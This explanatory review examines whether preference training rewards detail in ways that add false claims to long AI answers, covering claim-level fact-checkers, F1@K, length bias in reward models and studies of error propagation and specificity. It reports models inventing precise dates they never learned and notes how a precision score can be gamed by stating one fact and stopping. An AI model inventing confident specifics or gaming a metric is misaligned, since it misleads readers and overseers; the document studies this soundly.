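# Rewarding detail and informativeness as a cause of false claims in long AI answers

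## How models are trained on ratings and how errors in long answers are counted

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude in two broad stages. The models first learn to predict text, which gives them most of their knowledge. Later, people or other models compare their answers and pick the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. These raters tend to favour longer and more specific answers. But each added detail can be false, so training on ratings may increase the number of errors in a model's answers even without any loss of knowledge.

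Suppose someone types "Tell me a bio of" and the name of a film composer with a modest career. A short answer says in two sentences that she comes from Leeds and has written music for film and television since the 1970s. A long answer gives five paragraphs, with a birth date (27 April 1949), a conservatoire, a teacher, two prizes with their years, a marriage and a list of credits. A rater would probably choose the long answer if nothing in it looked wrong. But the long answer probably also contains more false claims, because it makes perhaps forty claims (statements that someone could check one at a time) and the short one makes five. If four of the forty are wrong, choosing the long answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the thirty-six correct details may be worth the four errors. The rater may also never have noticed the errors.

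### From ratings to training

Models are trained on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater judged better. Raters often mark their choice on a scale, such as five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. A long answer might make forty claims, and the record doesn't show whether particular claims, the tone or the layout decided the choice. Lambert also stresses that the winning answer is often not correct, since it only has to be better than the other answer and both may contain errors. Human comparisons are expensive, so many teams use a model as the judge instead.

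Developers cannot collect a rating for every answer a model might write. They therefore fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The usual version rests on a formula for paired comparisons. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is modeled as the logistic function of the difference in their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters pick the more detailed answer in 73 out of 100 otherwise equal pairs, the best fit scores the more detailed answer one point higher, whether the extra details are true or only look true.

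In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the chat model drifts far from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the chat model's own probabilities can serve as the score. An answer scores high if the model now finds it more likely than the starting model did. Putting that score into the logistic formula gives a rule for training directly on the pairs. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest steps for pairs where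 the rejected answer scores higher. DPO therefore trains any preference for detail in the data directly into the model.

A newer method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt. If four answers get rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so training pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answer with a weight of +3 and away from the lowest-scoring one with a weight of −2. The original version also divides these weights by the spread of the group's rewards. The rewards need not come from a reward model. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compute rewards largely with a program that looks up each claim on the web. This is a checked reward, meaning one that depends on comparing each claim with evidence.

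### Splitting an answer into claims

For answers of a paragraph or more, hallucination means false or unsupported claims about the world. Almost every long answer is partly right, so a single verdict on the whole answer would be of little use. Researchers instead split the answer into parts and judge each one.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later work followed. The researchers picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each. Annotators split the biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and a second group checked each statement against the English Wikipedia. The unit has to be this small because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported statements, as 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies did. Those sentences held 4.4 statements on average.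 The 2023 version of ChatGPT made about 35 statements in a biography of about 155 words, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which one language model splits the text and another judges each statement against passages from Wikipedia.

SAFE, a checker from 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone ("the film" becomes the film's title), drops claims it finds irrelevant to the prompt, runs several searches for each remaining claim and then judges it. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced VeriScore to address a problem with both earlier checkers, which break all of the text into claims. SAFE would extract "3.2 is a number" as a claim, and it turned one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that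 Longwood House is a place. Trivial and overlapping claims distort the count. VeriScore extracts only claims about a definite event or state, reads the neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns, and uses each claim as a search query. It is still widely used, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 as the extractor and judge. Newer checkers follow the same outline and mostly try to reduce the work involved. FaStFact, one of the checkers that *ElementCheck* (2026) uses for comparison, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips searches for claims the checking model is already confident about.

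*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic fact-checkers with three human annotators, who had full access to the internet and judged 786 claims from biographies. FActScore's checker agreed with the majority of annotators on 70% of the claims, SAFE on 84%, and the paper's own checker, which searches Wikipedia first and then Google, on 89%. FActScore does worse mainly because it checks claims against a single page. For example, it rejects the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the Wikipedia page on the actor Lanny Flaherty does not mention it. Min and colleagues had reported an error below 2% for FActScore, but that is the error in a model's overall score, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out, and their annotators, like FActScore, used only Wikipedia.

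An unsupported claim may still be true. When annotators working with Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. The remaining claims, about 42%, were inconclusive. Some were too vague to check, and for others the search results covered only part of the claim. An obscure but true detail can be marked unsupported just as an invented one can, so counts of unsupported claims overstate the number of errors, perhaps most for answers with the most obscure detail.

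### Adding up the claims

A checker first labels each claim in an answer as supported or unsupported. Factual precision is the share of claims that are supported, and the detail level is the number that are supported. Chen and colleagues prefer the detail level to length in words because a model can lengthen an answer by inventing things. The number of unsupported claims is the figure most directly related to how many errors a reader meets.

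Precision by itself is easy to exploit. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, point out that a model could score very high by stating the one fact it is surest of and stopping there. FActScore is more lenient still, because it averages only over the prompts that a model answers, and a refusal costs nothing. The common remedy is F1@K, which combines precision with a measure of completeness. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $S$ have support,

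$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and the score is zero if no claim has support. $K$ is the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete. Beyond it, further supported claims no longer raise $R$.

The biographies of the composer show how the measures can give different results. Suppose the short answer has four supported claims and one false one, and the long answer has thirty-six supported claims and four false ones. A third, even longer answer adds twenty claims to the long one, fifteen of them supported.

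| Answer | Supported | False | Precision | F1@20 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Long | 36 | 4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Even longer | 51 | 9 | 85% | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The long answer has higher precision than the short one but four times as many false claims, so which is more accurate depends on whether accuracy means precision or the number of false claims. The even longer version has more than twice as many false claims as the long one, and whether F1@K goes up or down depends entirely on the choice of $K$.

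As long as $S$ is below $K$, the formula simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$, so one more claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of having support exceeds half the current score. For the long answer with $K = 64$, half the score is about 0.35, so even a claim that is more likely wrong than right can raise the expected score. Once the answer has passed $K$, the required chance rises to roughly the answer's current precision, which is 90% for the long answer with $K = 20$. A large $K$ therefore makes the measure reward detail fairly strongly, even though a checker has looked at every claim.

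The same disagreements appear in published results. In one pair of training runs by Chen and colleagues, a model trained on precision alone reached 69.7% precision with 10.1 unsupported claims per answer, averaged over six sets of prompts. Adding a reward for detail raised precision to 74.5% and unsupported claims to 10.5. The rise of 0.4 is small, but it means that precision improved while the number of unsupported claims got slightly worse. An older case appears in *HalluLens* (2025), on LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that call for long factual answers. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision there, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

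Nobody has a principled way of setting $K$. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test, so a wordier generation of models would raise the standard of completeness for everyone. Chen and colleagues call the constant semi-arbitrary and simply report the detail level. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces the fixed number with a set of relevant facts collected from documents about the question, and measures how many of them the answer covers.

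Perhaps the most sensible practice is to report several figures together, as OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* does for GPT-5 and earlier models. The model gpt-5-thinking gave 7.2 correct claims per answer, 4.5% of its claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its answers contained a major error. For the earlier o3, the figures were 7.7, 12.7% and 22.0%. This is roughly one incorrect claim per answer for o3 and one in every three answers for gpt-5-thinking, which gave slightly fewer correct claims. OpenAI also uses research prompts, and its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* covers both LongFact and FActScore.

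### Two hypotheses about the cause

If training on ratings does add false claims to long answers, there are two ways to explain it.

According to the separate-cause hypothesis, raters' preference for detail is enough to cause false claims in long answers. Raters value a full answer so much that they accept some errors in it, including errors they know about. A rater who has checked all forty claims in the composer's biography and found four of them wrong may still prefer it to two short sentences. A model trained on such choices learns to include uncertain details, and better checking by raters would not prevent this.

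According to the limited-checking hypothesis, raters reward false details because they miss the errors. Looking up forty claims is slow and expensive, and a wrong date reads just like a right one, so raters give invented details the same credit as true ones. If every false claim were marked, raters would still value detail, but they would favour only true details.

Both explanations could be partly true, and the right fix depends on how much each contributes. If limited checking is the only cause, giving raters search tools or replacing ratings with checked rewards should solve the problem, even if raters still prefer detail. If the preference for detail is also a cause in its own right, better checking will remove the false claims that raters missed but leave those they were willing to tolerate. Developers would then also have to change how much a true detail counts relative to a false one.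 An experiment can separate the two causes by rewarding detail while checking every claim, and then counting the unsupported claims. It should use this count rather than precision, because precision can improve while the number of false claims rises.

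## Why longer and more specific answers contain more false claims

A long biography of the composer can contain more false claims than a short one for three reasons. It makes more claims, so it would contain more errors even if each claim were just as reliable. The added claims may also be less certain, because the model has already used the facts it knows best. Finally, some claims may be more specific, which makes them easier to get wrong. If the composer was born on 28 April 1949, "27 April 1949" is false but "the late 1940s" is true.

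These effects of count, certainty and specificity can occur separately. A model could add ten sentences about facts it reliably gets right, which raises only the count. It could also replace a decade with an exact date, which makes the answer more specific and barely changes its length.

### How far precision falls as answers get longer

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, a pattern that *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports for a Mistral model. This doesn't show that length causes errors, because a model may write more when it is uncertain.

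Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They kept the rest of the prompt the same. Factual precision in the biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The four-point drop matters more because the long answers also make many more claims. Suppose a biography makes 15 claims per 100 words and every unsupported claim is false.

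| Length of biography | Claims (assumed) | Precision | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 15 | 94.5% | 0.8 |
| 200 words | 30 | 92.2% | 2.3 |
| 500 words | 75 | 90.5% | 7.1 |

When a biography lengthens from 100 to 500 words, the number of false claims rises almost ninefold. The number of claims grows by a factor of five, and lower precision adds a factor of about 1.7, since 9.5% of the claims are false instead of 5.5%. If precision had stayed at 94.5%, the long biography would still have contained about 4.1 false claims. For the other subjects, the same calculation gives a rise from about 0.3 false claims to 2.3, with a factor of 1.6 from lower precision.

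The figure of 15 claims per 100 words is an assumption, and the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues checked had about 23. A higher figure would raise all the totals but leave the ratio unchanged, if long and short answers contain the same number of claims per 100 words.

The table can also be used to estimate how reliable the added claims are. Going from 100 to 200 words adds 15 claims, 1.5 of them false. That is an error rate of about 10%, nearly double the rate in the 100-word biography. Going from 200 to 500 words adds 45 claims, 4.8 of them false, or just under 11%. So GPT-4o seems to state its most reliable facts in the first hundred words or so, and after that the error rate among added claims rises only slightly. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o wrote each answer from scratch instead of extending the shorter one.

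Making more claims can lead to more errors even when a model needs no knowledge of the world. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in long fiction by models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and found that the number grew roughly linearly with length.

### The chance of at least one error

Some readers care less about the number of errors than about whether an answer is entirely correct. If an answer makes $n$ claims, each with the same probability $p$ of being true, and the claims are independent, then

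$$P(\text{at least one false claim}) = 1 - p^n$$

If errors are independent, the 100-word biography, with 15 claims and 94.5% precision, has a 57% chance of containing at least one false claim. For the 500-word biography, the chance is more than 99.9%. For the other subjects, it goes from 25% to 91%. Even a model with 99% precision would make at least one error in 53% of answers with 75 claims.

Independence means that an error in one claim doesn't make errors in the others more or less likely. This probably doesn't hold for real answers. A model may get almost everything right about a famous actor and very little right about an obscure judge, so its errors will cluster in the judge's biography. Suppose ten biographies make ten claims each, and ten of the hundred claims are false. The formula predicts errors in six or seven of the biographies, but if all ten errors are about the judge, the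 other nine biographies are correct. For a given average precision, clustering therefore makes the formula overestimate how many answers contain an error. It doesn't affect the expected number of false claims, which is $n(1-p)$.

Measured error rates are also lower per claim than per answer. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that search legal documents before answering. When GPT-5 used keyword search, only 1.6% of its claims in one category of questions were unsupported, but 22.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Across all the systems, most faulty answers had exactly one. But GPT-5 with a different search method produced two answers with eight or more, so unsupported claims seem to cluster in some answers.

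*HalluCXR* (2026) found a similar but uneven pattern in models that interpret chest X-rays. Among the longest fifth of answers, 97.3% contained a hallucination, compared with 34.6% of the second-shortest fifth. But the rate for the shortest fifth was 59.1%, partly because one model, BiomedCLIP, gave short answers that were often wrong.

### Why the added claims are less reliable

Zhao and colleagues used biographies to test three explanations for the fall in precision. The model may run out of facts it knows well, it may become less accurate as the preceding text gets longer, or its early errors may lead to later ones.

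One experiment tested the effect of preceding text with biographies in two sections. The first section covered early life or personal life and varied from 100 to 500 words. The second was always 200 words about the person's career. Precision in the career section went from 92.50% to 92.26% as the early-life section grew to around 400 words, and from 92.49% to 92.79% as the personal-life section grew. At these lengths, the amount of preceding text seems to make almost no difference.

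They then tested whether the model runs out of reliable facts, which they call facts exhaustion. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote two answers that each covered both topics, with 200 words per topic. The total length and the topics were the same, but the first condition required twice as much text on a topic per answer. Precision was 86.02% with 400 words per topic and 88.27% with 200. When the topics were early life and personal life, it was 82.49% and 85.35%.

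This supports exhaustion, but the effect is only two or three points, and lower certainty may not be its only cause. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how specific the claims were. A model that has to write 400 words about someone's childhood may add exact dates and the names of schools, so narrower claims could explain part of the lower precision.

One of their examples fits exhaustion poorly. At 100 words, GPT-4o wrote that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru became Chief Justice in Andhra Pradesh in February 2010. At 200 words, it wrongly put the appointment in 2009. The model had a better date available, since it gave one in the shorter answer.

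Another experiment suggests that running out of facts they know well is not the only reason models make more errors in long answers, at least for small models. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on five factual questions about each of 600 topics. The models answered the five questions first separately and then together in one long request. The questions determined which facts the answer had to contain, so a model could not start with the facts it knew best. Almost all the models were still more accurate when they answered the questions separately. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth.

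OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions and may have put the easier ones first, which could explain part of that fall. But this order would not explain why the models answered the same questions better when they were given each one separately.

### Whether one error leads to another

Error propagation is the most disputed of the three explanations. A model writes each word based on the text so far, so an early false statement could lead it to add others consistent with it. If this happened throughout an answer, errors would accumulate.

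Zhao and colleagues coded each claim in an answer as 0 if supported and 1 if unsupported, then measured how strongly each value correlated with those after it. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart, which they describe as a weak, short-term effect. They found the same pattern for GPT-3.5 and for Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation between neighbours was 0.18.

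When errors are rare, even a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring claims matters. If a share $q$ of claims is false and neighbouring claims have correlation $r$, the chance of a false claim is $q + r(1-q)$ after a false one and $q(1-r)$ after a true one. With $q$ at 9.5% and $r$ at 0.1, these are 18.6% and 8.6%, so one false claim roughly doubles the risk for the next. The effect disappears within two or three claims, so it can make errors come in small groups but can't explain why precision keeps falling between 100 and 500 words.

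The second test put an error in the first sentence of a biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, it changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The changes lowered precision in the first sentence from 97.08% to 82.95%. In the second sentence, precision fell only from 92.01% to 91.50%, and across everything after the first sentence it rose slightly, from 90.79% to 91.17%. This is good evidence that a wrong detail doesn't make the rest of an answer less accurate. The test was fairly mild, though, because little in an actor's biography depends on the exact birth date. A false profession or nationality might lead to more errors.

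Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from three families of open models. In biographies by Qwen3-32B, about 14% of claims were unsupported at the start of an answer, and the rate more than tripled by the end. For the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose by less than 2%, but it had little room to rise because it started at 97%. The title is somewhat misleading because, although the larger model's answers get worse faster in relative terms, 65.1% of its claims were supported overall, against 8.7% for the smaller one. Exhaustion would also produce a rise over the course of an answer.

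Chakrabarti more directly measured how much more likely a false claim is after another false claim than after a supported one. This ratio rose with model size, from 1.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 for the one with 8 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 29% of claims were unsupported after a supported one, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one. That difference corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2, close to the 0.18 that Zhao and colleagues found for a Llama model of the same size. The two papers seem to find effects of similar size and to disagree mainly about what to call them.

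Chakrabarti also tried to stop one false claim from leading to another. A stronger model scored the candidates for each next word, and where its scores disagreed sharply with those of the model writing the answer, the method made the most disputed candidates less likely. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. When applied only between one false claim and the next, the method prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. This is the best evidence that errors spread, but some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model's knowledge. Chakrabarti tried to rule this out by keeping the average disagreement between the models constant.

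*From Architecture to Output* (2026) replaced an early false fact in an answer with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different false fact worked about as well, so the drop may not show that early errors cause later ones. Perhaps any change would have helped, because nearly all the original answers had later errors, which left little room for a new continuation to do worse. The result was in the same direction for three models, including Qwen3.6-27B.

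Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that errors came in runs. The chance that the next fact was right fell to 24% after three wrong facts in a row and rose to 57% after four right ones. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. A model would produce long runs of right facts on the popular topics and wrong ones on the obscure topics even if earlier facts had no effect on later ones.

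An error probably makes errors in the next claim or two more likely. When accuracy keeps falling over hundreds of words, a better explanation is that the model is running out of reliable knowledge, although the main evidence for this comes from one model.

### Studies that seem to disagree

Zhao and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 as evidence that the literature is divided. But by their own summary, one of these, by Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE, also found lower precision in longer outputs, though without a systematic test.

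In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) studied models that describe pictures and sometimes mention objects that are not there. These false objects appeared mostly near the end of a description, whether it was long or short. They concluded that joining several short descriptions would not necessarily help. This finding is about where errors occur, so it doesn't show that a long description contains as few errors as a short one.

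There is stronger contrary evidence on whether errors become more common later in an answer. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in hallucinations towards the end of answers. This conflicts with Chakrabarti's results, and the reason is unclear. Even if the error rate stays constant throughout an answer, though, longer answers contain more errors.

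Precision can even rise with length. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) looked at answers with a falsified key fact. Precision started low and rose as the answers added easier claims, even though the false fact remained.

The wording of a length request can also matter. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a prompt that asked for a set length and structure cut the hallucination rate from 83.6% to 12.3% in one model and from 72.8% to 14.8% in another. Such a prompt probably changes which facts a model includes. Zhao and colleagues also controlled length by asking for it, which is a reason for some caution about their experiment too.

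More recent work on health research mostly supports the original finding. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared conclusions by models and research agents with those of published reviews. Longer conclusions had lower precision but covered more of what the reviews had found. The precision figures may be slightly too low, because a true statement that the review left out would count as unsupported.

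### Narrower claims

Making a claim more specific can make it more likely to be false, even if the answer stays the same length. If the composer was born on 27 April 1949, she was also born in 1949 and in the 1940s. A broader claim is true whenever the narrower one is, so it is at least as likely to be true. Checkers usually treat a full date as one claim, so a date with the right year but the wrong day counts as one false claim.

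In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT several times when the professor Mark Bils was born, and it answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The year was right each time, but the full date was wrong. The model had apparently learned only the year but still gave full dates, a kind of detail that raters tend to like.

Yona and colleagues measured how common this is with about 12,000 questions that each have correct answers at several levels of detail. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, they accept Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. They tested two of Google's PaLM 2 models and marked each answer twice, once accepting only the most specific correct answer and once accepting any of the correct answers. For the models' ordinary answers, accepting broader answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models rarely gave them. The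 researchers then sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what those answers had in common. For Bils, this would be "1958". With this method, accepting broader answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

The gain was largest for obscure subjects. Accuracy on the narrowest answers fell steeply as subjects became less well known, but accuracy with broader answers levelled off. The models seem to contain some information about these subjects, but in less detail. Yona and colleagues point out that some of the correct broad answers may be guesses, because a model could infer "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name but would be much less likely to guess the city.

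Newer models have the same problem. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four models for the birth and death dates of well-known people, then cut the answers to just the year. This raised Ministral 3 3B's accuracy from 38.36% to 74.53%, which means that more than half of its wrong answers were wrong only in the day or month. The accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model, rose from 50.00% to 83.33%.

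Ellinger and Groh also found that length is a poor guide to specificity. Extra words can repeat a claim without narrowing it. Two annotators compared pairs of answers and decided which was more specific. Comparing the answers by word count alone gave an agreement of 0.38 with the annotators' decisions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

For long answers, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure specificity by how many things a claim could apply to. If $E$ is the set of all people and $E_c$ is the set of people who fit the claim, the information in the claim is

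$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

The public database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. A claim that fits everyone, such as "is a person", scores zero.

Goren and colleagues' method splits an answer into claims and has the model rate its confidence in each one. If confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the model writes a series of broader versions, and the method keeps the most specific one that passes. It deletes the claim only if none passes. They compared this with deleting all uncertain claims, across five models and at equal amounts of retained information. On biographies by GPT-5.2, their summary measure of error was 36% lower with replacement than with deletion. The average reduction over all five models was 21% on biographies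 and 13% on LongFact. Many uncertain claims evidently contain something true that a broader version can keep.

A few extra words can make a true claim false. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard claimed in a demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had taken such pictures nearly two decades earlier. Without "the very first", the claim would have been true and still worth making. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value as the error drew attention.

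However, broader claims are less useful, even though a model that always gives the century will be right most of the time. Ellinger and Groh therefore score a wrong answer as −1, no answer as 0, and a correct answer by how far it narrows the possibilities. A correct year scores about 0.54 and a correct full date scores 1. They then trained each model to choose its own level of detail. For every question about a person, they sampled 20 answers, found the most specific value that at least 16 agreed on, and used it as the target. If the answers had too little in common, the target was "I don't know".

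Training raised Ministral's average score on dates, multiplied by 100, from −24 to 30, while a simple rule of never giving more than the year scored 15. The larger Gemma model scored lower after training (16) than with the rule (30). On types of question that the training had not covered, it also more often answered questions it had previously declined, and many of these new answers were wrong. Agreement among a model's answers shows what it tends to repeat, and it may repeat a false date as consistently as a true one.

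## What raters and reward models favour: length, information and specificity

If raters gave "the late 1940s" and "27 April 1949" the same credit, training on their choices would not reward a model for risking the exact date. Most studies find that raters favour the fuller answer. The strength of this preference varies between studies, largely because some lengthen answers by adding facts and others by adding only words, and people react very differently to the two.

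### Training on length alone

By 2023, developers knew that chat models wrote longer answers after training on ratings, but not how much of the improvement came from length. For *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preference data and used them to train LLaMA-7B, a small open model. The WebGPT data contains human judgements of answers to open-ended questions. Stack uses upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange in place of ratings. RLCD is synthetic data in which a model wrote both answers in each pair and was told to make one unhelpful.

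| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Win rate over the starting model, full reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

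Tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write. The win rates come from a panel of simulated raters built on OpenAI models.

Annotators chose the longer WebGPT answer only 55.7% of the time. If a reward model's scores depended solely on which answer was longer, the formula for paired comparisons would give the longer one a lead of only 0.23 points. But a correlation of 0.72 can arise without a strong preference among annotators if a reward model learns little besides length, and this seems to have happened. On most pairs, the reward models never learned to separate the two answers clearly. In most of the pairs they did separate confidently, the longer answer had won, and most of their confident mistakes were choosing a longer answer that had lost.

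Singhal and colleagues also grouped answers by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, this within-group rise was only 2% of the total, so nearly all the gain came from writing longer answers. It was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length allowed in training.

They then removed the reward model altogether and used

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{N} - 1\right|$$

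This reward depends only on length and is highest when an answer has exactly $N$ tokens. Models trained with it, with $N$ set to 156 for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, beat the starting model about as often as the normally trained models did. They won 48%, 43% and 48% of direct comparisons with the normally trained models.

A reward for length alone reproduced most of the gains from preference training, at least as judged by simulated raters that may themselves favour length. But this doesn't show that the longer answers were padded. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, the answers chosen this way were longer than those from length-only training but did worse against the starting model (48% and 52%, compared with 56% and 64%). Length-only training therefore seems to have changed more than length, and its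 answers may have contained more useful information.

### Information that readers want

Someone who asks for a biography of a composer presumably wants to know where she studied and what she wrote, so a rater is right to prefer a longer answer that covers both.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate this from a preference for length. They assume that the quality of an answer rises with the sum of two quantities,

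$$Q \propto D + H$$

where $D$ is desirability and $H$ is information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the prompt, which they measure as conditional entropy. It normally grows as an answer gets longer, but repeating a sentence adds almost nothing to it.

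To test this, they had GPT-4 answer 805 prompts in different styles and then judge each version against its ordinary answers. Answers pasted three times over were three times as long but contained no new information, and they lost more often than they won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details lost much more often. So even a model judge doesn't reward every kind of extra length.

Instructions to be concise or detailed had the opposite effect from padding. For this test, Hu and colleagues used both GPT-4 and 25 people who work in technology and know language models well as judges. The detailed answers won 61.6% of the human comparisons and the concise ones 10.8%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.8% and 16.0%, so people chose the concise answers less often than GPT-4 did.

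The preference for longer answers has a limit. When Hu and colleagues set a range of lengths for GPT-4's answers, the win rate went up and then down:

| Average length of answer | Win rate (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 67.0% |

The ordinary answers averaged 364 words, and answers nearly twice as long did best. Information mass was still rising at 913 words, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the win rate fell because very long answers become less consistent. Ten reward models ranked the answers similarly, all scoring the detailed ones highest and the concise ones lowest.

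Hu and colleagues repeated the human comparisons with length controlled, using reference answers from the same 200-word range as the answer under test. The win rate for detailed answers fell from 61.6% to 56.0%, and the rate for concise ones rose from 10.8% to 29.6%, which narrowed the gap from about 51 points to 26. Roughly half of the original gap therefore came from differences in length and the information that goes with it. The rest must come from other effects of the instructions, such as leaving out explanations.

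This framework is weak on the question of false claims because entropy measures how much content a text has, not whether it is true. An invented prize in the composer's biography adds about as much information mass as a real one. In theory the false prize should lower desirability, but Hu and colleagues lowered desirability with answers that were openly biased, illogical, contradictory or offensive. None of their tests put a plausible false detail into an otherwise good answer, so although they show that raters value information, they don't show that raters value it only when it is true.

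The amount of information people want also depends on the prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, expect people to want a fuller answer when they ask for a simple explanation of a topic than when they ask a narrow question, such as what makes garlic spicy. In Reddit data on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, they found that the correlation between length and human ratings varied between forums.

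Bu and colleagues also trained a reward model on WebGPT. It was wrong on 64% of the pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter answer and 19% of those where they had preferred the longer one. Balancing the training data by length reduced the first error rate to 37% but raised the second to 44%, and overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. The reward model had relied too much on length, but length had also helped it predict the annotators' choices.

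Bu and colleagues call the pairs where the longer answer won "length-sensitive", but they identified these pairs from the lengths of the two answers and did not ask anyone how much detail the question needed. Some of the longer answers may have won because they were clearer or more accurate, so the pairs are limited evidence about what annotators want.

### Detail as a sign of knowledge

A rater who doesn't check the composer's birth date may still count it in the answer's favour. A person who gives an exact date has usually looked it up or known it for years, so the date makes the rest of the biography seem reliable too. An exact date from a language model is weaker evidence of this, because the model can produce one whether or not it has learned the correct date. If raters reward detail for this reason, they should stop once they learn that the date is invented, as the limited-checking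 hypothesis predicts.

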